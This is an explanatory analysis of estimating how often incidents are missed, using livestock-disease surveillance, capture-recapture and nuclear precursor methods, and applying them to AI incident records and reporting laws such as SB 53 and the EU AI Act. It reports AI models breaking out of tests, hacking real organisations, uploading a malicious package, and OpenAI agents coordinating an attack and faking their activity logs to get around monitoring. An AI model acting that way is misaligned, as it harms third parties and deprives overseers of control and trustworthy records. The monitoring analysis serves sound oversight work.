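Countries usually calculate the probability that surveillance would detect an infection with a scenario tree, a method that Martin, Cameron and Greiner published with colleagues in 2007. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* calls it the reference method for complex surveillance systems. The tree has a branch for every way an infected animal or herd can be detected or missed. A French study of bovine tuberculosis, *Relative Contribution of Each Component of the French Ante-Mortem Surveillance System*, describes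 the calculation, which multiplies the probabilities along each path and adds the results for the paths that end in detection.

#### A small example

A country has 5,000 cattle herds and chooses a design prevalence of 0.2%, which is 10 infected herds. It has two kinds of surveillance.

The farmers are one. Suppose a farmer with an infected herd notices the signs half the time, calls a vet in 40% of those cases, the vet takes a sample half the time, and the laboratory recognises 90% of infected samples. The product is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09. With 10 infected herds, the chance that at least one comes to light is

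1 − (1 − 0.09)^10 = 61%

A system that misses 91% of infected herds can still have a reasonable chance of discovering that the disease is in the country, because it covers every herd. *Comparative assessment of passive surveillance in disease-free and endemic situation* makes the same point about coverage, using a model of a similar chain for a sheep and goat infection in Switzerland and in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

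The country also tests the blood of 200 herds a year, and the test finds 90% of infected herds. If it picks the herds at random, each has a 0.2% × 0.9 = 0.18% chance of turning up positive, and the survey's sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 0.0018)^200 = 30%

A survey can detect more for the same money by testing the herds most at risk. Suppose a fifth of herds contain imported animals and are five times as likely to be infected as the others. The average risk, counting an ordinary herd as 1, is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. To keep the overall prevalence at 0.2%, an importing herd must have a probability of infection of 0.2% × 5/1.8, or 0.56%. Testing 200 importing herds then gives a sensitivity of 63%, more than twice that of the random survey. *Evaluation of the application of the Czech Republic* recommends scenario trees for measuring the gain from testing high-risk animals. A Swiss study, *Using scenario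 tree modelling for targeted herd sampling*, started from a required sensitivity and calculated the smallest sample of high-risk farms that would reach it.

If the farmers and the survey miss cases independently of each other, the sensitivity of the whole system is

1 − (1 − 0.61) × (1 − 0.63) = 86%

The last step turns sensitivity into a probability that the country is free of the disease. If p is the probability beforehand that the country is infected and S is the sensitivity, then after a year without a case

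probability of freedom = (1 − p) / (1 − p × S)

Starting from even odds, one clean year raises the probability that a country is free of the disease to 87%. The next year starts from a slightly lower figure, because somebody may have imported the disease. If the chance of that is 1% a year, a second clean year raises the probability to 98% and a third to 99.5%. With further clean years it levels off at about 99.8%. If the country stops looking, the probability falls by about one percentage point a year.

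#### The same statement for an AI vendor

A vendor could copy the form directly by naming a failure rate worth worrying about, say one incident per million sessions, and stating the chance that its record would contain at least one incident if that were the true rate. That chance is 1 − e^(−rate × effective exposure), which is 63% for vendor A and 80% for vendor B. Vendor B could then say, "If our assistant caused one incident per million sessions, we would have had an 80% chance of recording one by now." A buyer can understand this claim, and an auditor can challenge it.

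The probability that an incident is recorded could be estimated with a probability tree. If an agent deletes files it should have left alone, monitoring software might read half of the sessions and flag 60% of the deletions in them, and staff might recognise 80% of the flags as real, so monitoring would record 24% of the deletions. The user might notice half of the deletions and complain about a fifth of those, and the support desk might trace half of the complaints to the agent, so complaints would record 5%. If the two routes miss cases independently, together they would record 1 − 0.76 × 0.95, or 28%. The total is probably lower, because a deletion that is hard for the software to spot may be hard for the user to spot too.

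Unlike AI vendors, vets know which disease they are looking for and have a laboratory test of measured accuracy. The French tuberculosis team could fill in the branches of its tree from published studies, a national database and expert opinion, including that of the national coordinator of tuberculosis surveillance. An AI vendor would have to guess most of its branches. Even a guessed tree has some use, because the vendor has to write down figures such as the 20% of users who complain, and someone else can then ask where they came from.

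### Anthropic searches its own records

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Later that month, Anthropic checked whether its Claude models had done anything similar and published what it found.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on Thursday 23 July the company began reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The same day it found runs in which Claude seemed to have done so, and it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. By Friday it had identified three incidents involving six runs.

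All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, Claude had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched the fictional target's, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. In the remaining run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

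The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so Anthropic had the transcripts for up to three months before anyone knew what was in them. Until 23 July the record of those 141,006 runs looked clean, and the rule of three would have put the upper bound at 2.1 affected runs per 100,000. The true rate was at least 4.3 per 100,000. Nobody had searched the record for such incidents, so its effective exposure was close to zero.

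The victims did not make up for that. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach at the time had not detected anything. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) also reported this. A sample of two is so small that it is compatible with victims noticing as many as 78% of such break-ins. The PyPI case is more instructive because a detector did work. PyPI's own security systems removed the package after about an hour, but nobody connected it with an AI model under test, and an incident that nobody traces to the AI is missing from the AI's record.

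#### The fourth incident

The July search of the files relied on an AI agent and missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic found the batch in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and had agreed to investigate the incidents. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, so the July statement that the earliest incidents dated from April was wrong.

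The fourth incident was a clear case. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its target, tried to give up, and could not because of a flaw in the exercise. It then got onto the internet and broke into a third party's system, where it gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model used up its computing budget.

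*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then ran a much wider search, scanning roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude read those in the second stage. The scan found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

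#### How good was the search?

The wide scan found four out of four known incidents, which sounds like 100%. Suppose it finds each incident with probability s, independently of the others. The chance of finding all four is s^4, and this falls to 5% when

s = 0.05^(1/4) = 0.47

So the result is compatible with a scan that finds only 47% of incidents. The same calculation for the July search, which found three of the four, gives a lower bound of 25%.

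The scan gives Anthropic's side some support, even though it found only 47% of the known incidents. If it was as likely to find unknown incidents, it would have had a 53% chance of missing one, but only a 4% chance of missing all five if there were five. It would therefore be unlikely that more than four remained undiscovered.

The 47% lower bound probably doesn't hold for unknown incidents. Known incidents are known because something about them was easy to find. The four known incidents were also similar, since they came from exercises that one firm built and had the same misconfiguration, and Anthropic already knew about them when it set up the scan. If they count as one test rather than four, the lower bound drops to 5%.

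The first stage of the search looked for internet access, so the clean result doesn't cover other kinds of harm, and the count includes only cases of "similar or worse severity", not milder ones. Within those limits, a search through 481 million transcripts is far better evidence than a record that nobody has searched. The search also added four incidents to Anthropic's record, while a developer that had the same four in its files and never looked would still have a clean record.

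### Measuring what a search misses

Researchers can measure detection deliberately rather than infer it from incidents that happened to turn up, but each method rests on assumptions that can fail.

#### Planted cases

The most direct way to measure detection is to plant fake incidents in the files, or stage them in a controlled setting, without telling the people or programs doing the monitoring, and count how many they find. If they find all of them, the lower bound on detection comes from the formula in the Anthropic example, applied to a larger number of cases.

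| Planted cases, all found | 95% lower bound on detection |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

Most of the improvement in the bound on the failure rate comes from the first few planted cases. With ten, the bound is about a third higher than it would be if detection were assumed perfect, and going from 10 to 299 removes only that third. Making ten realistic cases would be a better use of effort than making 300 quickly.

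The upper bound on the failure rate can account for uncertainty about detection. Suppose vendor B plants 20 incidents and all 20 end up in its record. To be 95% sure of the final figure, B can allow a 2.5% chance of error on each of the two unknowns. The lower bound on the recording probability is then 83%, and the 3 in the rule of three becomes 3.69. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3.69 divided by 83% of 2 million sessions, or 2.2 per million sessions. If B had assumed that it records every incident, the bound would have been 1.5 per million.

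This assumes that the planted cases are as hard to find as the real ones. People who invent incidents tend to invent the kind they already know how to recognise. The method also assumes that monitoring staff cannot tell a planted case from a real one and do not look harder when they suspect a test.

Replaying old incidents is an easy substitute. When Anthropic did this, its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour. The classifiers (screening programs) that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic had studied in depth, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. New monitors that read the models' reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the worst, and caught the others. Catching three out of three incidents is compatible with a detection rate of 37%, and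 catching two out of three with a rate of 14%. Some of these monitors are also new, and a monitor designed with particular cases in mind will tend to catch those cases.

Planted cases can also show that a monitor is switched on. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and revised its assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk as a result. If a monitor is off for 11 months of a year, a year with no recorded incidents counts as only one month, and the upper bound on the incident rate is twelve times as high. A weekly test case would reveal such a failure within weeks, provided it went through the same channel as the traffic the monitor had stopped covering.

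#### Double review

In a double review, a more careful reviewer looks for incidents in a sample of what the first reviewer dismissed. This tests the first reviewer on real material instead of artificial planted cases.

Randomly auditing the transcripts that a detector set aside works well when incidents are common and badly when they are rare. The first stage of Anthropic's wide scan set aside about 472 million transcripts. If an auditor read 3,000 of them at random and found nothing, the rule of three would put the upper bound at one missed incident per 1,000 transcripts, or 472,000 in total. If the auditor read a million and found nothing, the bound would still allow about 1,400. A random audit can therefore rule out a high rate of missed incidents among these transcripts, but it can't rule out a handful of serious ones.

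The Czech and Swiss approach to livestock applies here, so an auditor should read the runs where incidents are most likely, such as long runs, runs with access to tools, and runs in exercises from the same supplier. The audit also assumes that the second reader would recognise an incident the first reader missed. If both are copies of the same model, or people who trained together, they may miss the same incidents, and their agreement is then weaker evidence than it seems.

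#### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and fishing again. If half of the marked fish turn up in the second catch, the second catch probably contains about half of all the fish. The same reasoning applies to two independent searches for incidents. If one search finds a incidents, the other finds b, and m are on both lists, the estimated total is

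total ≈ a × b / m

Suppose a company's security team finds 12 incidents, an outside auditor finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The auditor found half of the security team's 12, so the auditor's 10 are probably half of all the incidents, which would make the total 20. The two lists together contain 16 different incidents, so about four are missing from both.

The method needs two searches that cover the same period and systems, and a reliable way to tell when two reports describe the same incident. The searches must also be independent, so that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. They usually aren't, because some incidents are easy for everyone to find.

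Suppose a company has had 100 incidents and searches for them twice. Twenty are conspicuous, and each search finds 90% of them. The other 80 are quiet, and each search finds 5% of those. Each search then finds about 22 incidents, and on average about 16.4 appear in both. The capture-recapture formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, which gives 22 × 22 / 16.4, or about 30 incidents. Judging by the overlap, each search appears to find about 75% of all incidents, but it finds only 22%. When searches tend to miss the same incidents, the estimate is too low, so it is better read as a minimum.

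Anthropic's two scans show another way this estimate can mislead. The July search found three incidents, and the later wide scan found the same three and one more, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, with none missing. The formula gives that result whenever one list contains all of the other. The people running the wide scan already had the July results, so they were bound to check that it had found those three.

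A list from a different source would help more, such as PyPI's log of removed packages or security companies' records of break-ins they investigated without finding a culprit. The people who compile those lists don't know what is in Anthropic's transcripts, and they make different mistakes. But Anthropic's own list was empty in early July, so the overlap, m, would have been zero and the formula would have given no estimate.

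### METR's doubts about Anthropic's methods

Developers try to detect a model's tendency to cause incidents as well as the incidents themselves, and here too the question is whether they would notice it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the six months to July. In it, Anthropic argues that there is a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning that its models pursue aims their developers did not intend. The previous report rated this risk "very low". Anthropic lists as a limitation that some forms of misalignment may be harder to find than it expects.

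Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's earlier review (2026) of a report on Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment assessment was.

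The likelihood ratio makes the objection precise. Suppose, using invented figures, that Anthropic's methods would produce a verdict of "low" 95% of the time if the risk were low and 70% of the time if it were higher. A reader who began with a 10% probability of higher risk should lower it to 7.6% after reading the verdict. If the methods would miss a higher risk that often, the verdict should change the reader's estimate only slightly.

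Jurkovic and colleagues judged the risk low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. Limited capability is outside evidence about the failure rate, so it doesn't depend on how good the monitoring is. But the next model will be more capable, and a developer that has relied on limited capability will then need monitoring that it can show to work.

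Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the conclusions did not change during Anthropic's review. METR's investigation of the four hacking incidents is under a different agreement, which gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information, so METR can search where Anthropic did not.

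## Reporting rules, thresholds and near misses

Anthropic publicly disclosed the four break-ins it found in its own files in 2026, although no American law clearly required it to. A developer's disclosure duties depend on the reporting regime, meaning the rules that set who must report which events, to whom and how fast, and who may read the reports.

### How a rule shapes its own count

Suppose AI agents cause 200 incidents a year in some country. The law covers only the largest developers, whose agents cause 120 of them. It requires reports only of incidents above a certain severity, and 5% of the 120, or 6, are that severe. The developers discover 80% of those in time for the annual count and report 70% of the ones they discover. The expected number of reports is 3.4, and the chance of a year with no reports is about 3%.

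If lawmakers raise the threshold so that only 0.5% of incidents reach it, the expected count falls to 0.34 and the chance of a year with no reports rises to 71%, although the agents behave exactly as before. No other part of the regime can change the count as much. Perfect compliance would raise the 70% to 100%, but changing the threshold can change the count by a factor of ten or a hundred.

Reporting deadlines have a limited effect because they usually run from the day a company discovers an incident, so they never begin for a developer that doesn't search its files. If discovery takes two months and the law then allows 15 days, a count that closes on 31 December misses the last two and a half months of incidents, or 21% of the year's total. A 72-hour deadline would reduce that to about 18%, while finding incidents a month sooner would reduce it to 13%.

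Penalties and confidentiality affect whether a company reports an incident it knows about. A fine works only if someone else could find out about the incident, so it is a weak threat when the evidence is in the company's own logs. Confidential reports may be more candid, since plaintiffs and rivals can't use them, but outsiders then can't check the incident count.

Companies cannot report incidents they missed, even when reporting is mandatory. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, therefore recommend combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports.

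### When the threshold moves

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has changed a crash-reporting threshold partway through a data series. In June 2021 it ordered companies to report crashes involving driverless cars, such as Waymo's, and driver-assistance systems, such as Tesla's Autopilot. The order covered almost any driverless-car crash that caused even slight damage, but covered driver-assistance crashes only if they involved a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or a pedestrian or cyclist.

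NHTSA loosened the order, effective 16 June 2025. Companies no longer have to report a driverless-car crash that damages only property unless the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. They also no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if a towed vehicle was the only reason to report it. They now have five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one.

Suppose a carmaker's driver-assistance system averages three crashes a year in which a vehicle is towed but nothing worse happens. The carmaker had a 5% chance of a year without a report under the old order, and is certain to have no reports under the new one. A buyer who compares 2024 with 2026 will see an apparent improvement even though the crash rate has not changed.

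Changing which crashes must be reported can greatly change the count. Only 22% of driverless-car crashes passed the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's police-report test, so the same driving would have produced far fewer reports if the order had covered only those crashes. Comparisons of crash counts from before and after June 2025 should use only crashes that both versions of the order cover, such as those in which an airbag went off.

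NHTSA's data also show that a uniform rule can produce uneven counts. In the first ten months, Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 reported driver-assistance crashes. Tesla has many cars with driver assistance on the road, and they send crash data to the company automatically, while some other carmakers learn of a crash only if a customer complains. NHTSA warned readers not to use the counts to rank manufacturers.

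NHTSA does enforce the order. In October 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco after another car knocked her into its path. Cruise left the dragging out of its reports and agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty. NHTSA could catch the omission because there was video, a victim and a city police force, but there may be none of these when an AI agent breaks into a system.

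### The AI rules in December 2026

METR (2026) compares the main laws on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The reporting duties below also include those under the EU's high-risk rules and the new federal demands.

| Rule | Who must report | What | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the largest models, roughly those trained with over 10^25 operations | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
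| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers of AI for uses such as hiring, credit or medical devices | Serious incidents | Up to 15 days | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same size of model | Essentially the same definition | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | January 2027 |
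| Illinois, SB 315 | Same size of model | Essentially the same definition | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in danger | January 2027 |
| White House task force | All AI companies | Incidents involving their models | Immediately | October 2026 |

#### The EU

The AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed, sets specific deadlines. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Companies that have not signed, such as Meta, must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

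The Act's separate duty on high-risk systems covers far more companies, and harms that are much more ordinary, such as software wrongly rejecting loan applicants. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until December 2027, an absence of official reports about AI hiring tools in Europe will mostly reflect the fact that the duty does not yet apply to them.

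#### California

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the four kinds of critical safety incident that SB 53 recognises. The first two are unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk coming true, where "catastrophic" means a single event that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". It does not require anyone to be harmed, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it.

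According to the committee, lawmakers narrowed the bill late in the process by limiting some categories to events that actually cause harm and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The law's stricter duties begin at $500 million in revenue, and for a company of that size the maximum penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

The reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Members of the public can also file them, through a portal that Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes as confidential. The text of the law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, exempts these reports from public-records requests. It also lets the office accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute, even if that rule doesn't require any reports to California. A developer using that option would drop out of the state's count even if it had not become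 any safer.

#### New York and Illinois

The New York and Illinois laws start on 1 January 2027 with essentially California's definition, so they will miss most of the same kinds of incident. New York may still get more reports. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the duty there also applies when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, whereas California's applies only once one definitely has. A company that reasonably believes its model committed sabotage but can't prove it would have to tell New York.

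Illinois will also require annual outside audits from 2028. These could raise the share of incidents reported to the state, although METR notes that auditors will check whether a company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) puts Illinois's first annual summary in 2029, two years after California's.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would override the reporting rules in all three laws, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. That could happen before anyone has much data.

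#### The federal government

On 8 October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications on the department's public website during testing. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, then said in a statement that companies must disclose incidents and repair the damage. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the statement called this a national security obligation but named no enforcement mechanism or penalty.

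Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whom the task force chose to design the reporting process, separately promised to use tools including export controls against companies that don't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon's Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don't Cooperate*. Export controls could cost a developer far more than California's $1 million penalty, but nobody has said what would trigger them. Companies can't tell which events they must report, so the number of federal reports will depend partly on how nervous each company is about being penalized.

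The clearest definitions are in voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in October, which Hoefer (2026) describes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The guidance defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the limits its operator set, whether or not an outsider is harmed. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Jailbreaks, in which a person tricks the model into misbehaving, don't count as control incidents.

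### The Hugging Face hack under two laws

In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents had set up, and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were trying to steal the answers to the test.

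At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had reported a death, an injury or damage on the scale of $1 billion, so three of the four reporting categories did not apply. The case for the fourth, deception, is stronger than Snow's answer suggests, because the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which is an attempt to get around monitoring. Mission Local describes the reporting duty as limited to events outside evaluations. In the bill, that exception applies only to deception in a test designed to elicit it, and OpenAI was testing hacking skill.

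The remaining requirement is "materially increased catastrophic risk". A model that can escape, coordinate with hundreds of copies and falsify its logs seems riskier than one that can't. One could also argue that the agents were only trying to pass a test, and that nothing they did came near causing 50 deaths. The law doesn't define how large an increase is material, and the developer makes the first judgement.

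Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. If Wiener is right, the hack would have appeared in California's record under SB 1047 but does not under SB 53. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI itself now wants a stronger law.

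OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but commentators disagree on whether it had to. In *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, Fischer and Presta (2026) argue that the Act's definition of a serious incident may not cover the hack. Nobody died or was hurt, no critical infrastructure failed, and there was no serious harm to property or clear breach of fundamental rights. The European Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding.

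Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the hack was reportable but that future ones may not be. The Code of Practice supports the first conclusion, since OpenAI signed it and it gives five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But an escape by a model that a company is using only for research and development before putting it on the market might fall outside the duty altogether, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes such models.

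The AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient and opened an investigation. The same event led to no report in California, so comparing the two official records would not show whether OpenAI's models behave worse in Europe.

### California's first summary

The Office of Emergency Services must send the Legislature its first annual summary of critical safety incidents on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The summary will combine the incidents and leave out names. Fischer and Presta report that no breakout had clearly met the reporting bar by the end of November 2026. A count of zero is therefore quite likely, and readers will be tempted to take it as a sign of a good first year.

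At least five of the year's break-ins are already public, the one at Hugging Face and the four by Anthropic's models. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover Anthropic's cases either. A reporting regime whose definition excludes break-ins like these will record none whether there were five or 500. Its empty record therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change a reader's opinion about breakouts.

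The summary will be somewhat more informative about the events that the definition does include. If developers noticed and reported all of them, the rule of three would put the upper bound at 3 reportable incidents a year across all developers. A disaster that killed 50 people would be in the newspapers anyway, but deaths that are harder to trace to a model could be missing from both the newspapers and the summary.

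The summary could reveal something new about deception, because a model that deceives its developer leaves no victim who might tell a journalist. Suppose the covered developers had either ten cases of serious deception in 2026 or one, and had a 10% chance of noticing and reporting each case. The chance of no reports is 35% if there were ten cases and 90% if there was one, a likelihood ratio of 0.39. Having no reports would then be mild evidence for one case rather than ten. If the chance of noticing and reporting each case is only 1%, the ratio rises to 0.91 and having no reports is almost no evidence.

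There is little reason to expect a high probability. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

A summary with one or two entries would be more informative than an empty one, even without developers' names. A single deception report would mean that a developer had caught its own model being deceptive and thought the episode serious enough to tell the state. But a reader couldn't tell whether three entries came from one developer or three, or calculate a rate based on how much any developer's models were used.

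The office could make even a count of zero incidents useful by also publishing how many reports it received. The law requires it to review every report from a developer but only permits it to review reports from the public, and the summary covers only incidents that it has reviewed. "We received 30 reports and none met the definition" would show that people use the system and that the zero is mostly due to the threshold. "We received none" would suggest that few people know the portal exists, or that companies aren't reporting. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for later policy, and they want California to make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. Publishing the number of rejected reports would be an easy first step.

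### Near misses

A company with no serious incidents may still have had dozens of events that nearly became serious. Some regimes count these near misses as incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), for example, defines an incident as an event that caused harm or could have, and notes that there was no agreed definition as of July 2025. Two databases can report very different totals for the same company if only one of them counts near misses.

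Near misses are evidence about the monitoring as well as the system. Clean sessions alone could never fully reassure the buyer who doubted that a vendor's monitoring worked. If the vendor's record contains 40 near misses and no incidents, the monitoring evidently works, at least for events like those 40. A long run without incidents can then bring her probability that the assistant is unsafe close to zero. She should worry more about a vendor with the same use but no incidents and no near misses.

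#### Precursor analysis

The nuclear industry has the most developed method for estimating a failure rate from near misses. Meltdowns are too rare to give a reliable rate on their own, so since 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run the Accident Sequence Precursor program to assess how close each serious malfunction came to damaging a reactor's core.

Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid and one of its two backup generators fails to start, but the other works and nothing is damaged. An analyst marks the grid and the first generator as failed in the plant's risk model and leaves everything else at its usual failure probability. If the second generator fails 1 time in 50, and the operators then fail to restore power in time in 1 case out of 20, the event had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in core damage. The Commission counts an event as a precursor if that chance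 is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

Adding up the chances gives the number of core-damage accidents that the events would have produced on average. Here is an invented record of 1,000 reactor-years without an accident:

| Chance that the event would have ended in core damage | Number of events | Expected accidents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 0.0040 |
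| 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 0.0030 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 60 | 0.0006 |
| Total | 94 | 0.0076 |

The estimate is 7.6 accidents per million reactor-years. Without the near misses, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3,000 per million. More than half of the estimate comes from four events, so it depends much more on how close the worst near misses came to an accident than on how many there were.

Near-miss reporting can identify dangers before they kill anyone. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at 9% power, and they recovered in time. Eighteen months later the same sequence began at Three Mile Island with the reactor at nearly full power, and about half of the core melted. The information that could have prevented the accident already existed, but nobody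 had made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island received it.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the model of the safeguards that held. In 2011 the tsunami at Fukushima flooded nearly all the backup generators at once. Multiplying their separate failure probabilities would have given that event a probability close to zero.

An AI vendor could do the same calculation. Suppose a coding agent tries to delete a live customer database 12 times in a million sessions, and a request for human approval stops it each time. If people approve such requests by mistake 1 time in 20, and the backups fail 1 time in 50, each attempt had a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the data. The estimate is 0.012 losses per million sessions, while the rule of three, applied to the record of no losses, gives an upper limit of 3. If only half of the attempts were logged, the estimate doubles to 0.024.

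The 1 in 20 approval rate is the least reliable figure in the estimate, because people who see hundreds of approval requests a day stop reading them. If they approve half, the estimate is ten times higher. Unlike a power company, the vendor can measure the rate by adding harmless fake requests to the queue. It can also rerun the scenario a thousand times in a sealed copy of the system and count how often the agent goes further, which no one can do for Davis-Besse.

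#### The severity pyramid

A much easier shortcut is to assume that minor and major events come in a fixed ratio. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention* that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury. Frank Bird's study of about 1.75 million accident reports, published in 1969, found 1 serious injury for every 10 minor ones, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. Safety trainers draw these figures as a pyramid with deaths or major injuries at the top.

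If the ratio of 300 near misses to one serious incident held for AI, a vendor with 60 near misses and no serious incidents could estimate that it should have had 0.2 serious incidents. It could also promise that halving its near misses would halve its serious incidents.

Neither inference is reliable. Heinrich's original records are lost, as the safety engineer Fred Manuele has pointed out, so nobody can check how he got his figures. The ratio of minor injuries to deaths also differs greatly between hazards. Back strains are among the most common workplace injuries and almost never kill anyone, while falls from roofs often do. An employer that buys better chairs will reduce the minor injuries at the bottom of the pyramid but not the deaths at the top.

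Something like that seems to have happened in the United States. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 3.6 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in private industry in 2009 and 2.4 in 2023, a fall of a third. The rate of fatal injuries was 3.5 per 100,000 workers in both years. (Some of the fall may reflect employers recording fewer injuries, which would also break the ratio.)

BP's refinery in Texas City had a good record on personal injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in March 2005. Injury rates count accidents such as slips and falls, which have little to do with whether a tower overfills with fuel. The independent panel that reviewed BP's refineries concluded that the company had mistaken its low injury rate for evidence that its processes were safe.

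Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang compared major American airlines in a study published in 2000 and found that those with more nonfatal incidents on record had, if anything, a lower risk of passenger deaths. This may be because careful airlines report more of their incidents.

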